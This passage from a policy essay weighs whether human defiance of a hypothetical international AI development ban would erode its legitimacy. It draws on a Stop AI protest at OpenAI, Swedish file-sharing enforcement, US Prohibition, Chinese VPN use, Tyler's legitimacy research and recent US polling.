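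One supporter of an AI ban has already gone to jail. On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent international ban on AI development, chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026) reports that police told them they could continue on the public sidewalk a few feet away, but they refused to move. Officers cut the chain, and a jury later convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher in her late sixties, of four misdemeanours, including trespassing and unlawful assembly.

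The judge dismissed one count, interference with a business, over free-speech concerns, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* (2026). He sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven, and she began on 14 August 2026. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, had testified for her, but the jury did not accept her defence that the protest was necessary. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* quotes David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, suggesting that she could become "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". The comparison is loose, because Parks broke the segregation rule she opposed, while Kaufmyn did not object to trespass law.

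Kaufmyn's protest still fits Rawls's definition better than most releases of a banned model would. She acted openly and went to jail, and the blockade ended when the chain was cut with bolt cutters. Rawls allows protesters to break a law other than the one they oppose, and to contest the charge. He might object that the chain interfered with other people's freedom to go to work. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, went further and said that the protesters had endangered public safety.

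Whether the blockade was justified is more doubtful, partly for reasons that also apply to developers. The threat she fears is a disputed forecast, so Dworkin's objection to anti-nuclear protest would apply to her, and she had been to jail before over nuclear disarmament. The evidence on the second condition is mixed. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 less than five months before the blockade, so other people worried about AI had sought legislation and failed. But that was one bill in one state, and Stop AI only later shifted its attention from the companies to San Francisco's City Hall. "Really, they're the ones that need to stop those companies," Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF.

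A definition of civil disobedience broad enough to include developers who publish banned models may also include sabotage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a later paper in which Celikates says that civil disobedience is compatible with massive disruption and the destruction of property. If his definition covers an anonymous upload of banned weights, it probably also covers activists who disable a data centre's equipment at night, as long as they are part of a principled movement. Rawls would not count either act as civil disobedience.

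## Whether defiance would erode the ban's legitimacy

Defiance might lead politicians to repeal an AI software ban, but only if enforcement came to look futile or unfair and people then stopped believing they ought to obey the ban. Some defiance is likely, since hobbyists would keep banned models and a vocal minority of maintainers would refuse to comply. The later steps are much less certain, and the best evidence on them comes from laws against file sharing, alcohol and foreign websites.

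### Laws that many people broke

In Sweden, sharing copyrighted films and music online had long been illegal, but copyright owners could rarely find out who was doing it. On 1 April 2009 a new law, known as IPRED after the European directive behind it, let them ask a court to make internet providers identify customers. *Intellectual Property Law Compliance in Europe* (Svensson and Larsson, 2012) reports two surveys of Swedes aged 15 to 25, one about three months before that date and one six months after it. Each survey had 1,047 respondents, and the second used a fresh sample.

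| Answer | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Never download illegally | 21.6% | 38.9% |
| Download illegally every day | 10.6% | 6.4% |
| Think enforcement laws will stop people sharing files | 28.5% | 38.1% |
| Think file sharing is wrong merely because it is illegal | 24.0% | 30.1% |

The law did change behaviour, apparently through fear. Svensson and Larsson also asked how much nine kinds of people, from mothers to neighbours, minded illegal downloading, and how much the respondents cared about those opinions. They combined the answers into a score from 1 to 7 for the social pressure to obey. The score stayed at the bottom of the scale in both surveys. An earlier study using the same method found 3.76 for speed limits and 4.80 for drink-driving.

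They conclude that the law left social norms unaffected, which is slightly too strong. Respondents reported more disapproval from all nine kinds of people in the second survey, though it was still weak. An ordinary t-test on the nine averages from each survey gives the same results as the published significance tests, so those tests seem to have compared only these eighteen numbers. A test on so few numbers would easily miss a small change. The fall in downloading is uncertain too. People may have become less willing to admit to it once copyright owners could trace them, and legal streaming was growing at the same time.

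File sharing soon recovered from the fall, according to The Local's *Support for file sharing remains high in Sweden* (2012), and Svensson told the paper that the law had "no support in the public's sense of justice".

Young Swedes saw little wrong with file sharing before the government tried to enforce the law, so defiance cannot have eroded the norm against it. More likely, the norm was already weak, and that caused the defiance.

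American Prohibition began with far more support. Forty-six of the 48 states ratified the Eighteenth Amendment, and from January 1920 federal law forbade making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks, though not drinking them. The MIRI draft would similarly stop new models but let people keep using old ones. Because nobody recorded illegal sales, Miron and Zwiebel's *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* estimates drinking from mortality, mental health and crime statistics. It estimates that drinking fell to about 30 per cent of its earlier level, rose to 60 or 70 per cent within several years, and barely changed immediately after repeal.

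Other estimates vary. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect and might even have increased drinking. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) found that it cut cirrhosis, a liver disease common among heavy drinkers, by 10 to 20 per cent. Miron worked on all three papers, so the disagreement comes from data and method, not from rival groups of economists.

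In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, Hobbs and Roberts (2017) studied a restriction in China that people could evade without punishment. The government blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, but users could still reach it through a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through another country. In a sample of 419,279 posts tagged with a location in mainland China, the average number of people posting each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376. One VPN program rose overnight from 1,229th to 6th among the most downloaded iPhone apps.

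Hobbs and Roberts found no sign that the block made Instagram more attractive to new users. Users who stayed had received more likes and comments before the block than those who left, so habit seems to explain their persistence better than anger does. But the new software they used to get around the block also gave them access to other blocked sites. Views of banned political pages on Chinese-language Wikipedia jumped, and people who had joined Twitter to follow pop stars began to mention the Hong Kong protests.

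In each country a great many people disobeyed, but the restriction probably still reduced the forbidden activity for a while. Whether a ban on AI software would look futile under similar defiance depends partly on what officials had promised. If they had promised to remove dangerous models from the world, a journalist could easily embarrass them by downloading one. Hidden copies of old models would be little evidence of failure if officials had promised only to stop larger ones from being built.

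### Whether people would stop feeling bound

Svensson and Larsson repeat a common warning that a law against something everybody does may lose its credibility. They did not test this, because their surveys covered file sharing but not confidence in the law.

In spring 1984, interviewers for the psychologist Tom Tyler telephoned a random sample of 1,575 Chicago residents, and a year later they reinterviewed 804 of them. Respondents gave their views of the police and courts, described any recent dealings with them, and said how often they broke everyday laws. Tyler's summary, *Obeying the Law in America*, reports that people's moral view of an act most strongly influenced whether they obeyed, followed by how legitimate they considered the authorities. Both mattered independently of the risk of punishment. He lists copying software among the offences that part of the public doesn't consider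 wrong.

Tyler relied on people's own reports of minor offences. His evidence on how personal experience of the police and courts affected people came from only 652 respondents in the first round and 291 in the second, fewer than the headline sample suggests. Criminologists have since objected that surveys like this show only an association, and that law-abiding people may simply think better of the police. Later researchers split legitimacy into two beliefs, that an institution behaves properly and that people have a duty to obey it. Developers might persuade the public that officials were running a ban badly without persuading anyone that it was all right to ignore it.

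If Tyler's ranking holds for AI, people's opinions about the danger would affect their compliance more than developers' behaviour would. A person who thinks it wrong to publish a tool for making viruses is unlikely to change his mind because strangers publish one. Someone who used a banned model for his correspondence and saw no harm in it would obey mainly out of respect for the authorities, or fear of them. Publicised defiance and clumsy enforcement could make people like him much less willing to obey. Researchers do not seem to have tested directly whether watching experts break a law weakens other people's sense of duty to obey it, so this step in the argument is largely a guess.

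### What Americans think now

Americans favoured restraint on AI in the autumn of 2026. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

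Support for stopping AI development depends on the question pollsters ask. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 30 per cent of respondents wanted to pause powerful AI until its safety could be assessed, 47 per cent wanted to slow it down for the same purpose, 14 per cent preferred the present pace and 5 per cent wanted to go faster, according to El Balad's Arabic news report *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Yet 68 per cent of voters backed a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026).

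These results can all be accurate. People who prefer a slowdown to a pause may still support a bill when a pollster only lets them accept or reject it. A ban on superintelligence also sounds narrower than a ban on AI. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence.

Mandatory safety rules are more popular than any halt. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 1,007 likely voters faced a series of forced choices in June and preferred mandatory standards to every alternative. In a separate question, 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. When Gallup asked who should write the rules, only 16 per cent would let each company write its own. Supporters of a ban that replaced standards people already liked would have to justify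 its extra severity.

No pollster seems to have asked the public about banning open-weight models, so it is hard to say whether people would side with the developers. In the Quinnipiac poll, about 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and volunteers could appeal to that distrust by presenting their models as an alternative. But 73 per cent were worried that future AI could threaten human survival, and 81 per cent put safety ahead of leading the race to innovate. On balance, the public would probably start on the government's side.

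That support could split along party lines. The AP-NORC poll found that about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. If politicians in one party sided with the developers, many of its voters might follow, regardless of their own views on the files. The developers have less reason to expect support from young people, because people under 30 were more concerned about the pace than people over 60.

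All these respondents were judging a ban that had cost them nothing. Prohibition was popular in advance too.

### From public doubt to repeal

Prohibition is the best example of mass disobedience followed by repeal, but drinking had recovered perhaps half of its decline years before the states ended Prohibition in December 1933. Defiance probably helped discredit the law, but the Depression seems to have determined when it ended, by making alcohol taxes and brewing jobs attractive.

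Swedish voters reacted faster. In June 2009, two months after IPRED took effect, the Pirate Party won more than 7 per cent of the Swedish vote in the European elections. The new law was not the only grievance, since a court had convicted four men linked to The Pirate Bay that April. The party lost its seats at the next European election, and the government kept the law.

Governments can also respond to evasion by tightening control. Chinese users began reporting trouble with VPNs in November 2014, and by January Beijing had reportedly strengthened its firewall. Hobbs and Roberts can't be certain that the Instagram evaders prompted this. In New York, the judge in the DeCSS case treated mass copying as grounds for a permanent order.

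Repeal would be harder still if the ban rested on a treaty like the MIRI draft, because legislators would also have to break with the United States, China or both. Chip makers and cloud companies would lobby for repeal whether or not developers defied the ban. Defiance might give them examples of the ban failing, but they would have other arguments.

### How defiance could win support

Programmers have been most persuasive when they made a rule look absurd, as they did with the encryption controls. An AI ban with carelessly set thresholds would invite similar stunts. To work, a stunt would have to be quick to explain and use harmless software, since few people would think it absurd to ban a model that designs viruses.

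A sympathetic defendant can damage the ban's legitimacy more than a clever stunt can. Adobe dropped its complaint against Dmitry Sklyarov within a week of his arrest. Under an AI ban, the equivalent defendant might be a student facing prison for adapting an old model to a minority language. Prosecutors could avoid creating such a defendant by pressuring Hugging Face and GitHub to delete files instead, since companies that do so attract little sympathy.

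Unequal enforcement would probably do the most damage to the ban's legitimacy, because Tyler's research suggests that people judge authorities largely by whether their procedures are fair. The ban would look unfair if officials prosecuted volunteers while large companies obtained exceptions, or if government departments kept using forbidden models. Journalists can expose this unequal treatment without breaking any law, as Reuters did with the federal website that used an Alibaba model. Defiance would therefore add to the damage mainly by provoking prosecutions that people could compare with the treatment of companies and government departments.

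Experts can also dissent without breaking the law. Most people can't judge whether a model could help a terrorist, so they have to trust somebody who can. If leading researchers testified that the forbidden models were safe, the ban would lose support faster than it would from thousands of uploads. In 2024 Fei-Fei Li's criticism of SB 1047 carried weight in Congress even though part of it was wrong. Supporters of a halt have experts too, including many of the AI company employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition.

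### How defiance could backfire

In *The Activist's Dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) tested how the public responds to protests seen as harmful or highly disruptive. They ran six experiments, three of them preregistered, on movements that included animal rights campaigners and opponents of abortion and of Donald Trump. Reading about extreme tactics, such as blocking highways or vandalising property, reduced participants' support for the movement in all six experiments and for its central cause in five. Participants who thought the tactics immoral felt less connected to the protesters and identified with them less.

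Protesters can lose the support of people who agree with their cause. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research in which liberals turned against anti-Trump protesters for blocking cars headed to a rally. The researchers also surveyed 121 activists. All but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and they tended to expect that this would win support. Programmers who discuss a ban mostly with one another might make the same mistake about defying it.

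The experiments are a limited guide to AI. Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that every participant saw a protest, but in reality extreme protests reach far more people than moderate ones. A movement could lose some support per viewer and still gain from the attention. Uploading a file also inconveniences nobody directly, so the public would consider it extreme only if they thought it dangerous, as many would given how worried people already are. Willer adds that extreme tactics may lose a movement less support when it opposes a repressive government, and that American civil-rights marchers won support although they were highly disruptive in their time.

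Actual harm would be much worse for the developers. If police traced a deadly attack to a model that a well-known activist had released in protest, the government could answer his principles by pointing to the victims. Weak evidence might be enough. MakerBot removed gun designs from its site after the Newtown shooting, although the killer had not used a printed gun. Investigators would often be unable to show that a particular copy of a model had made the difference, but politicians might act before they tried.

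Developers could also lose sympathy by looking self-interested. A startup that published a banned model would have trouble convincing anyone that its motive was free speech. Volunteers could face the same suspicion, because the loudest objections to restrictions on open models have come from companies with money at stake.

### If only developers reject the ban

Even if the public accepted the ban, it might work badly without the consent of people who understand the technology. The MIRI draft depends on whistleblowers, and inspectors would need programmers to tell them whether a training method was on the forbidden list. In *The Role of Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Shaping Public Support*, Sunshine and Tyler surveyed New Yorkers about the police and found that legitimacy strongly influenced whether people cooperated with officers, as well as whether they obeyed the law. Reporting a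 burglar is easier than reporting a friend from an open-source project, so the finding may understate how hard it would be to get developers to cooperate.

Consent to the ban matters most for detecting projects that need many people. By the earlier estimate, a secret attempt to match Kimi K3 within a year would need the owners of about 120 clusters. If each owner independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the project during the year, inspectors would have about a 70 per cent chance of hearing about it. If contempt for the ban cut each owner's chance to 0.1 per cent, the inspectors' chance would fall to about 11 per cent. A hobbyist with one model on one hard drive needs no accomplices, so nobody may be able to report him, however much other developers approve of the ban.

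Intermediaries can also withhold cooperation lawfully. Swedish internet providers challenged IPRED in court, and by the time Svensson and Larsson wrote, copyright owners had hardly used their new powers. The law may also have made some users harder to trace. *Compliance or Obscurity?*, which draws on the same pair of surveys, reports greater use of online anonymity services afterwards.

A government would not need every developer's help to enforce the ban, though. A few hundred willing specialists could staff an inspectorate, and the signatures on the employees' petition suggest that it could find them. Tracking chips through sales records and electricity use depends even less on developers' goodwill. If only developers doubted the ban's legitimacy, their doubts would therefore weaken the restrictions on research and small-scale fine-tuning much more than the cap on large training runs.

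### What might keep consent, and what it would cost

A narrow ban, covering only very large training runs and a short list of dangerous models, would not restrict most open-source developers. It would also give protesters fewer absurd cases to cite. But a narrow ban would weaken as algorithms improve. At the rate Scher and colleagues estimate, one year of progress would let a developer train a model as good as DeepSeek-V3 within the MIRI draft's training cap. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, reopening the argument over the ban each time.

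Exemptions for safety researchers, teachers and defenders against hacking would meet some of the most reasonable objections. But someone with an exemption might share the model files, as probably happened with LLaMA. Universities and companies would also get permits more easily than hobbyists, who would resent it.

In *The public wants a say in AI development*, Gold (2026) reported a demand from a September poll that hearings would respond to. Hearings would also fit Tyler's finding that people care about fair procedures. The emergency power in the MIRI draft would be less arbitrary if the council had to hold a hearing, with published reasons and a place for independent developers, before voting on an emergency change to the research limits. However, officials might be unable to explain why a method is dangerous without teaching it to the audience. They could hold closed sessions with vetted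 experts, but most developers would then have to take the result on trust.

A gradual start could reduce evasion. Hobbs and Roberts expect people to learn how to evade a block when it is sudden, they have no substitute for what they lost and punishment is unlikely. China slowed Google down for years before blocking it completely in 2014. A government could phase in its rules and keep older open models legal as substitutes. But advance notice would give everyone time to download software before it became illegal, and people could still misuse the older models.

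An expiry date would give opponents a vote to campaign for, which might make lawbreaking seem less necessary and harder to defend. But it would also encourage companies to keep their teams and chips ready for the ban's end, and a distracted legislature could let the ban lapse by accident. One compromise would be to keep the cap on training permanent but make each entry on the list of forbidden research expire unless officials renewed it. The drawback is that researchers could publish a method once its entry lapsed, and renewing the ban would not make the method secret again.
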